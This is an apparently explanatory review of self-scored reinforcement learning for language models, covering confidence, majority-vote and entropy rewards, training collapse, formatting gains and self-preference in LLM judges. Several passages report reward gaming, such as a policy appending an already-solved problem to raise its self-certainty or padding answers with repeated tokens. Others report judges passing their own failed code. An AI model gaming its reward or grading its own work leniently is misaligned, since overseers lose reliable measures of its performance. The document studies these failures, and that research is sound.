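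The proof for average log-likelihood assumes that the covariance is positive, but it may not be when responses differ in length. Suppose a policy gives a one-token answer half the time and otherwise picks one of ten equally likely ten-token answers. The short answer has an average log-probability of −0.69 and each long one has −0.30. The reward moves probability from the short answer to the ten long ones, which increases the entropy over responses. Despite these gaps, Zhang and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily under all three rewards in training runs that used GRPO with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.005$).

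### Rewarding the majority answer

A majority vote replaces likelihood with agreement but is just as circular. The policy writes several responses to a question, and each one earns 1 if its final answer is the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. In He and colleagues' analysis, the ideal result of one round is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

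Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The probability keeps rising because the KL penalty in each round is relative to the current policy. If the penalty were always relative to the original model, the probability would stop at 0.64.

He and colleagues proved that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update makes some minimum amount of progress towards the ideal result. If each update reaches the ideal result, the gap $1 - p$ is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or about 0.37 at $\beta = 1$. With smaller updates, $p$ still converges to 1, but more slowly.

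In the limit, the policy is the starting model restricted to responses that end in the majority answer. Those responses keep their relative probabilities, so the policy can still write many different derivations, whereas rewarding raw likelihood would favour a single text. But the theorem holds whether or not the majority answer is correct.

The assumption of a stable majority is reasonable with many samples but doubtful with few. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a vote among seven samples picks the less likely one 39% of the time. A few such votes early in training could change which answer wins. He et al. checked the assumption on four maths problems, and the majority answer never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 13% to 99.8% over 50 steps. However, these votes used 1,024 samples each, while their usual training setup takes only eight.

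A reward that stays fixed during training can still destroy a policy's accuracy. In another experiment, the votes were collected once and kept fixed. After 1,024 updates on them, the policy earned the maximum reward, but its accuracy on three sets of competition problems had fallen to zero.

For other self-computed rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof that assumes likelier responses earn higher rewards. They exclude self-certainty because it violates this assumption. Length-averaged log-likelihood can also violate it, as the example with short and long answers shows. So the paper's claim that all such rewards sharpen the starting distribution rests partly on experiments.

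### Can a policy learn anything from itself?

A policy that trains only on its own responses and scores receives no new facts about the right answers, so it seems odd that it could improve at all. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes this objection precise. It implies that nothing computed from the starting model can contain more information about the right answers than the starting model does.

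Huang and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that the improvement is computational. Anyone who knows the number 8,633 has all the information needed to find its prime factors, but finding them takes some work. Checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. A model's most likely response can also be hard to find but easy to score.

Their proof that finding the likeliest response can be NP-hard uses the max-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They construct an artificial model that assigns each point to a group at random. It then writes a token that is more probable when more links run between the groups, and a final token that makes the best division part of the likeliest response. Sampling from this model and scoring a response are both easy. But a fast way to find its likeliest response would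 also solve max-cut quickly, and no fast way to solve max-cut is known.

Training could do some of this search in advance, so that later users get high-scoring responses without drawing many samples. This answers the objection that self-training can't help, but it doesn't show that those responses are good. Huang and colleagues call it a tacit assumption that the likeliest response is useful. Using exact search, Yoshida and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's likeliest response is usually empty, so perfect sharpening would usually teach the model to write nothing.

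### How many samples sharpening needs

Huang and colleagues call a policy sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely response a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Any $\delta$ below one half is good enough in practice, because picking the most likely token at every step will produce any response that has a probability above one half. Each token in such a response must also have a probability above one half, given the tokens before it.

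The difficulty of reaching this point depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{*}(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $y^{*}(x)$ is its likeliest response to prompt $x$. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the average number of samples needed to see that response once. If the response's probability is 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is 505, and the second half contributes 500 of that.

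Suppose an algorithm can learn about the starting model only by sampling responses to random prompts and seeing their likelihoods. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total number of samples $m$ must be at least

$$m \gtrsim \frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^{2}\,\big(1+\log(C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon)\big)}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of models under consideration and $\gtrsim$ hides a constant factor. Poor coverage therefore makes sharpening expensive for any algorithm of this kind, and halving the share of failed prompts takes almost four times as many samples.

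A simple method nearly achieves this bound by drawing several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on the likeliest. Adjusting the number of samples for each prompt reduces the dependence on $\varepsilon$ from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. For example, if a sampled response has a probability of 0.1, the algorithm can stop after about 30 samples, because any likelier response would have at least a 96% chance of appearing by then.

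Reinforcement learning with a frozen scorer also has difficulty when the top two responses are nearly tied. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 must be raised to a power of about 43 before the first response is nine times as likely as the second, which means $\beta \approx 0.024$. Picking the most likely sample doesn't have this problem, since even a tiny difference decides the choice. But reinforcement learning can deliberately explore responses that the current policy rarely writes. Huang and colleagues show that, for some simple models, exploration removes the dependence on coverage and can exponentially reduce the number of samples needed.

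The network must also be able to represent the sharpened policy. Huang and colleagues construct a small model that always gives two possible first tokens the same probability, because it represents them identically. The model's most likely response begins with one of these tokens, so training cannot raise that response's probability above one half.

Sampling the single likeliest response is unrealistic for long answers. If that response has 300 tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each, seeing it once takes about 50 trillion samples on average. Huang and colleagues therefore extend their results to responses that are almost as likely, which helps if there are many of them. They also report that 50 samples from their models almost always included a correct answer. This is encouraging, but the theorems concern coverage of the likeliest response, not of correct answers. In the earlier example with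 a right answer at 0.30 and a wrong one at 0.35, both turn up within a few samples, but a fully sharpened policy always gives the wrong one.

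## What have experiments with self-scored training found?

Self-scored training often improves small language models about as much as training on correct answers does, but it usually ruins them if it continues. Papers disagree partly because their experiments differ in training length, starting model and measure of improvement. Nearly all the experiments use maths problems, where researchers can check a model's answers afterwards even if its training didn't use the correct ones.

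### Gains without labels

The best-known method is Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Intuitor is GRPO with the current policy's self-certainty as the only reward. They used it to train on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, without the solutions. They also ran GRPO with the correct answers as labels. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a maths test and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

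| Model | Maths: before | Maths: Intuitor | Maths: labels | Code: before | Code: Intuitor | Code: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B (fine-tuned) | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

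On maths, Intuitor came within 2.4 points of label-trained GRPO for every model here. It also improved chat, raising the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's length-adjusted win rate on a standard benchmark from 4.5% to 12.8%. Training on labels raised it to 8.5%.

Rewarding the answer that the model gives most often does about as well. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), and it can train a model on the same questions it has to answer. When Zhao and colleagues used this reward on the MATH training problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6% on the maths test, the same as with real labels. But majority voting needs a short final answer that a program can extract and compare.

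A third approach, entropy minimisation, rewards the policy for low average entropy in its next-token distributions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 from 59.1% to 79.8% in 60 training steps.

### Does a live scorer resist gaming?

Zhao and colleagues found it safer to score responses with the live policy than with a frozen copy of the starting model. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its average self-certainty. Responses became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. The same training stayed stable with the live scorer. In theory, the live scorer looks riskier, because it sharpens a policy faster and gives a perfect score to any policy that always writes the same thing.

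This is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. Zhao and colleagues trained their smaller models for only 58 steps and the larger Qwen2.5 models for 117. When they first tried the recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, with a live scorer, the model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. They stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, cutting the learning rate to a third and sampling more answers per problem.

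They also report that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better after Intuitor training than after training on labels. But this comparison pools answers to different questions, so it may partly reflect which questions were easy.

Other live rewards did much worse in their tests.

| Reward | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | Qwen2.5-3B | Responses quickly became short and accuracy dropped sharply |
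| Log-likelihood per token | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses became too long and training destabilised |
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | After a few updates, the model wrote the same character for every prompt |
| Negative entropy | Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy peaked near Intuitor's level, then declined steadily |

The first two results are what we would expect from the effect of length on likelihood. Raw likelihood has the clearest theoretical basis of any self-computed reward, but it failed almost immediately as a training signal.

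Self-certainty also failed when Zhao and colleagues maximised it directly by differentiating the score. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. They attribute Intuitor's stability to GRPO, which uses the score only to compare answers within a group.

### The gains peak early

Zhang and colleagues trained on the same MATH problems for 80 steps, using self-certainty as the reward. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500.

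| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

Three of the five models peaked early or never improved, and ended well below their starting scores. A fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, improved at first but then fell below its starting score. Only the model specialised in maths kept improving. The first row is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' result, since their Qwen2.5-3B still scored 61.2% after 58 steps with the same reward and the same number of problems per step. Small differences in the set-up evidently have a large effect on the results.

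The other two rewards did not always reduce accuracy below its starting point. With negative entropy, Qwen3-4B still scored 78.8% on MATH500 at step 80. But on the much harder AIME 2025 problems, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to a peak of 61.5%, then fell to 30.8% by step 80. Qwen2.5-3B fared worst. Its training collapsed by step 20 with length-averaged log-likelihood and by step 40 with negative entropy.

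Zhang and colleagues attribute the instruction-tuned model's decline to its low starting entropy, which leaves little useful sharpening to do. To test this, they averaged the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved. However, mixing in the instruction-tuned weights also makes a model better at following instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. Zhao and colleagues' instruction-tuned Llama model also gained 4 points, so instruction-tuned models don't always get worse.

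He and colleagues followed training for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, and rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers. At first the model matched or beat one trained with labelled answers on three competition tests. Then its answers matched the majority more and more often while its accuracy fell. They repeated the experiment with five self-computed rewards, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

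When training failed, rewards based on raw probability tended to produce very short answers, while entropy-based rewards often led the policy to pad its answers with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict.

### How much of the gain is formatting?

Maths benchmarks usually give credit only if a program can find the final answer, for example inside a box. A model can therefore improve its score by learning to finish its answers and box them. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Qwen2.5-3B by counting correct answers and correctly formatted answers separately on MATH500.

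| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its separate counts add up to 261, so it seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Either way, the rise from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps came entirely from formatting, and the model solved no more problems than before.

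Part of the reason is that, after training, models use words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" less often. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer to a trigonometry problem but kept checking it until it reached the length limit, so it never boxed the answer. Less checking helps at first but hurts later. After 80 steps of entropy minimisation, the same model added up the terms of a polynomial incorrectly and boxed the result without checking it. The untrained model had solved this problem correctly and confirmed its answer by substituting numbers.

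Some of Zhao and colleagues' results also look like formatting effects. Before training, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on competition maths but only 48.0% on school maths, which is much easier. Intuitor raised the school maths score to 86.4%. A model that could already solve most competition problems probably didn't have to learn school maths.

Formatting may explain some of the programming gains too. For one problem, Zhao and colleagues show what Qwen2.5-3B wrote at successive stages of Intuitor training on maths. Up to step 20 it returned the placeholder from the prompt, "YOUR CODE HERE", but by step 40 it wrote a correct program. The label-trained model sometimes returned the placeholder or refused to answer, so part of Intuitor's advantage on code may come from attempting more problems. Training Intuitor on programming problems instead of maths gave the same LiveCodeBench score, 15.3%.

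The gains came early, which fits the idea that the model was learning formatting, since formatting is quick to learn. Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.8% in ten steps, but after 58 steps it was at 61.2%. Training with labels was slower, reaching 59.6% after ten steps, but it later reached 63.6%.

This suggests a modest use for self-scoring, as preparation for training on labels. One pass through the data with Intuitor followed by one with labels gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with labels. Averaging the advantages from Intuitor and from labels throughout training was no better than using labels alone.

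### Models that improve under random rewards

Scores can also rise for reasons other than formatting or the policy's confidence. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. So a higher score after self-scored training doesn't show that the policy learned from its own confidence. The experiment also needs a run with random rewards for comparison.

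Random rewards can make a policy more confident under GRPO, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Without this limit, the updates should cancel on average, because each response is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. With a limit of a factor of 1.2, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Tokens that are already likely therefore have more room to rise. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes random-reward training with this limit as mainly changing entropy.

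Researchers disagree about why more confidence should produce better answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems during pretraining. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and attributes the gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation, and notes that its training data aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math.

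Intuitor's gains on one model, Qwen2.5-3B, don't come from just any reward, since the model's performance got much worse when Zhao and colleagues assigned rewards of 0 or 1 at random. They also argue against contamination by citing a 7-point gain from Intuitor on OLMo 2, whose training data are public.

The problem is more serious for Qwen2.5-Math. It was the only model in Zhang and colleagues' table that kept improving, and Li and colleagues tested their endogenous reward on a larger version. Neither comparison included random rewards, so some of those gains might have appeared even without a useful reward signal.

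### Training on a few problems

To see what self-scoring does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems. The reward was length-averaged log-likelihood, and each run made 100 passes over its one problem with eight samples per pass. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its greedy answer was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

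The result depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring sample was usually correct. In the two problems the model learned to solve, its greedy answer was wrong at first but the likeliest of the eight samples was usually right, which is when sharpening helps.

Training on a problem that the model kept getting wrong could still improve its results on other problems. He and colleagues likewise saw accuracy on AIME 2024 rise after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model can't have improved by learning the rewarded answers, so the gain must come from something more general, perhaps formatting or greater confidence, as with random rewards.

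The number of training problems also affected stability. He et al. trained with majority voting on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

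Their explanation for the stability is that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Majority voting may also contribute, because once all eight answers to a problem agree, every advantage is zero and the problem no longer drives updates to the policy. A small set reaches this point quickly. Likelihood rewards have no such stopping point, so the stability might not carry over to them.

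Test-time training normally uses small training sets. He et al. trained on the 40 questions of the AMC 2023 competition without their answers, and accuracy rose and stayed up on both those questions and AIME 2024.

They also found a use for the collapse. For seven models, they counted the steps of majority-vote training until the reward agreed with the true labels less than 1% of the time. They compared that number with each model's gain on AIME 2024 from ordinary training on labels.

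| Model | Steps until collapse | Gain from label training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

Models that collapsed later gained more from labels. The collapse time predicted the gain better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in 256. Finding the collapse time took 1.2 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for a full training run. He et al. say the measure requires no correct answers. That is true of the training, but detecting collapse requires them because the paper defines it by comparing the reward with the true labels. Seven models from three families are too few to show that the pattern holds generally.

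### Replacing the score

In 2026, several groups tried to keep the early gains while avoiding the collapse. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, introduced VIGOR, which scores a response by how much the network's parameters would have to change to make it likelier. For a response of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$S(x,y) = -\sqrt{T}\;\Big\lVert \nabla_\theta \Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big) \Big\rVert_2$$

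where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and the double bars measure the length of the gradient. A small gradient means that the response already fits the policy well. VIGOR ranks the responses to each prompt by this score and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1.

The factor $\sqrt{T}$ corrects for response length. Averaging over more tokens lets their gradients partly cancel, so the gradient norm fell from about 180 for 250-token responses to about 90 for 1,000-token ones. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ made the two norms nearly equal. Without this correction, the policy learned to write longer and longer responses, and its accuracy collapsed.

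VIGOR still measures confidence. Suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The gradient with respect to the two logits has a length of 0.14 if the response contains the likely token and 1.27 if it contains the unlikely one. As a token's probability approaches 1, its gradient shrinks to zero. A policy that always answers with the same word, whatever the question, would therefore get a perfect score from VIGOR, just as it would from a live likelihood reward.

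On Qwen2.5-7B, VIGOR averaged 69.8% over three maths tests, compared with 66.5% for Intuitor and 67.1% for label training. On the 3-billion-parameter model, VIGOR matched label training at 59.1%. But the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 36.9% to 32.7% with VIGOR and to 24.5% with Intuitor, while label training raised it to 38.2%.

Other researchers combine several internal rewards. In May 2026, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues argued in *Two is better than one* that relying on a single internal reward can cause gaming, entropy collapse and worse reasoning. Their framework uses several and keeps them separate with a normalisation method from *GDPO*.

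For example, suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0 on one reward and 0, 1, 1 and 0 on another. Adding the rewards first gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO treats the first three responses as equally good. Normalising each reward before adding gives about +0.73, +0.42, +0.42 and −1.58, which keeps the first response distinct from the second and third.

Combining two rewards can prevent a particular exploit if text that scores well on one scores badly on the other. For example, raw likelihood favours short answers and average likelihood per token favours padding, so each could limit the other. But two scores from the same policy contain no outside information about which answer is right, so if the policy is confidently wrong, both may reward the same mistake.

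### Selective Internal Feedback

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose the most recent fix and also report the clearest evidence of collapse. They trained models with Intuitor for one pass through the MATH dataset. Qwen3-1.7B reached 73.4% on held-out problems at step 30 but 0% at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also fell to zero, although Zhao and colleagues had reported a gain for the same model.

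The drop was smaller in another of the paper's comparisons, where Intuitor fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. Lu and colleagues used 64 problems per step, half as many as Zhao and colleagues used for their small models, so one pass through the data involved about twice as many updates.

They also prove that comparing scores only within a group, as GRPO does, isn't enough to prevent collapse. Their artificial policy begins each response with one of three tokens, B, C or W, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Only C is correct, but the policy's predictions are most certain after W and least certain after B. Training on self-certainty first moves probability from B to C, which raises the chance of a correct response to 0.52. It then moves probability from C to W, and that chance falls to zero.

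Their own method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), tries to reward a response only if its confidence is consistently high. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the self-certainty values of all tokens in a response from highest to lowest.
2. Average the values in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread evenly along this ranking. Responses shorter than 550 tokens take no part in training.
3. Compare every pair of responses to the same question. One beats the other if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
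4. Give a reward of 1 to a response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest. If all the rewards are equal, skip the question.

A few extremely confident passages therefore can't decide a comparison on their own. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 12 maths and science tests. Lu and colleagues used labelled validation problems to pick the best checkpoint for every self-scored method except SIF, for which they used the final checkpoint.

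| Method | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| VIGOR | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| TTRL | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with labels | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor and VIGOR on all three models without needing labels to decide when to stop. It also beat label-trained GRPO on both Qwen models, by 3.1 and 1.5 points, but not on Llama. Labels contain more information about which answers are right, so SIF's advantage probably comes from how it trains, such as skipping short responses, rather than from judging answers better. Running GRPO with labels and the same filters would test this. The largest gain was also on Qwen2.5-Math, and the comparison again has no random-reward run.

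It isn't clear which part of SIF prevents the collapse. Lu and colleagues removed the windows and the minimum length, so that a response only needed a higher average self-certainty than three quarters of the others to be rewarded. After 40 steps of test-time training, this version averaged 46.8% on five tests, close to the full method's 47.2%. But with eight responses, the simpler rule rewards the two most self-certain. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the top two for a full pass over MATH in a separate experiment, accuracy rose to 75.9% and then fell to 6.1%. Forty steps may be too few to show which parts matter in a longer run.

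Discarding responses at random didn't solve the problem either. Final accuracy was 0% with 10% of responses discarded, 3.1% with 20%, and 15.1% with 40%. Lu and colleagues ran each of these experiments once.

### How far the results carry over

Self-scored training has improved benchmark scores, but these results come from a narrow range of conditions. The models have at most 14 billion parameters, most belong to the Qwen family, and most of the training problems have a single checkable answer. The largest gains often came from base models that had not yet learned to finish and format their answers. Instruction-tuned models have less of this to learn, and the one Zhang and colleagues trained got worse from the start.

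Results from Qwen don't transfer reliably to other models. VIGOR beat label training on Qwen2.5-7B, but in Lu and colleagues' comparison, even the best checkpoint of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct trained with VIGOR scored 3.1 points below the starting model. Zhao and colleagues could not get Intuitor to work on the base version of that Llama model. The model's accuracy stayed near zero, probably because it had never learned the chat format. Zhao and colleagues also found that incomplete or confusing questions could lead a policy to write more problem-like text instead of answering.

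Someone using these methods without labels also has to decide when to stop training, and the score is no help because it keeps rising after accuracy begins to fall. SIF held its gains for 115 steps, but He and colleagues' most stable runs lasted about 1,000 steps before collapsing. In their experiments on arithmetic puzzles, asking the policy to check its answers in words worked much better than rewarding its likelihood.

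## Is it safer to ask the model in words whether its answer is good?

To get a verdict in words, the training program shows the policy a finished response and grading instructions. The reward can be the score the policy writes, such as 4 out of 5, or the probability it gives to a word such as "Correct", much like P(True) in the calibration research. This second kind of reward is $\pi(\text{“Correct”} \mid x, y, v)$, where $v$ is the grading instructions, whereas a likelihood reward is $\log \pi(y \mid x)$.

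Asking the model in words avoids some of the problems with likelihood. A correct answer in unusual words has a low likelihood but can still get full marks. The policy can also reason before it gives a mark, for instance by substituting a solution back into the equation, which can catch an error it missed while writing. If it can't tell the responses apart, it can give them all the same mark, which leaves the policy unchanged in GRPO.

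But the same network writes the answer and grades it. A policy that has learned a formula incorrectly will probably use the same wrong formula to check its answer.

### Self-rewarding language models

The best-known version of this idea comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times. Following a grading prompt, it wrote a short justification and then gave up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one.

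| | After human examples | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of response pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The paper attracted so much interest because the model became better at both writing and grading. Some of the higher win rate may come from length, since responses became 2.3 times as long and GPT-4 judged them. However, the researchers saw the same trend when they compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one.

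The loop also had outside help. Before the model saw any grading examples, it agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to filter the examples, which raised agreement by 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-training added only 3. Another model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop training. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more than the examples. With a prompt that described five levels of quality instead of adding up points, agreement before the examples was only 26.6%.

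### The generation–verification gap

A verdict is useful for training only if it picks out answers that are better than the policy's average. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that grades them, and $J$ is accuracy. The function $w$ turns the verdict $\hat u_g$ into a weight, usually 1 for answers kept and 0 for answers discarded. With these weights, the gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

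To estimate the gap, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and asked the model for one verdict on each answer. Suppose 64 of the answers to a question are right, and the model keeps 48 of those and 16 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, so the gap is 25 points. Because the filter reweights answers within each question, the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones does not increase the gap.

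Measuring the gap before training also separates the model's judgement from gains due to formatting. Two of the models tested became more accurate than the answers they were trained on, because they also learned the required answer format.

The table shows results for two Qwen2 models on trivia and on small Sudoku puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid.

| Task | Type of verdict | Model size | Accuracy of all answers | Gap in points |
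|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Probability of "Correct" | 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia | Probability of "Correct" | 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku | Reasoning, then a verdict | 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Sudoku | Reasoning, then a verdict | 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result makes sense, since recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, yet only the largest models could use this to improve. A particular policy may therefore be unable to check its answers even when the task is easy to check in theory.

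Song and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. A policy that gets better at writing answers must therefore also get better at judging them to keep the same gap.

### How long the improvement lasts

In practice, a model's judgments don't seem to stay useful for long. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on answers to school maths problems that the models had generated and approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It closed about as quickly for the 72-billion-parameter model as for the 7-billion-parameter one. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability it gave to "Correct" instead of reasoning first, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

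The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a single attempt was more likely to succeed, but a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain any correct answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to identify rare correct answers as correct, so training made those answers less likely.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in maths, which fits the falling GSM8K scores in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. To address this, its method has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

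*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but it defines the judge's reward as $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, the current policy's log-likelihood, so the guarantees are about sharpening. They apply to verdicts in words only if those verdicts rank responses in roughly the same order as likelihood does, and asking in words would then add little.

### How likelihood can return through the verdict

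There is some evidence that a model's verdicts partly follow likelihood. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those written by other models and people. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to make them better or worse at recognising their own writing, and the preference grew stronger roughly in line with this ability.

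A policy's general preference for its own text doesn't matter much when it grades only its own responses, because GRPO subtracts the group average. The danger is a bonus that differs between responses, such as one for the policy's most typical wording.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a bias of this kind. They measured how familiar a response is to a model by its perplexity:

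$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

Lower perplexity means higher log-likelihood per token. Wataoka and colleagues tested models on pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared, and found that most of the models favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. For most of these models, whether they had written the response themselves made little difference.

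They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) computed perplexity with GPT-3 instead, and found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than expert annotators did.

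Perplexity probably doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared how each judge treated its own and other models' code at similar perplexities. Even among the quarter of responses with the lowest perplexity, judges wrongly passed their own failures about 1.5 times as often as other models' failures. Self-recognition predicted the bias better than perplexity did. Judges were lenient towards code they identified as their own, but slightly harsher than average towards their own code when they didn't recognise it.

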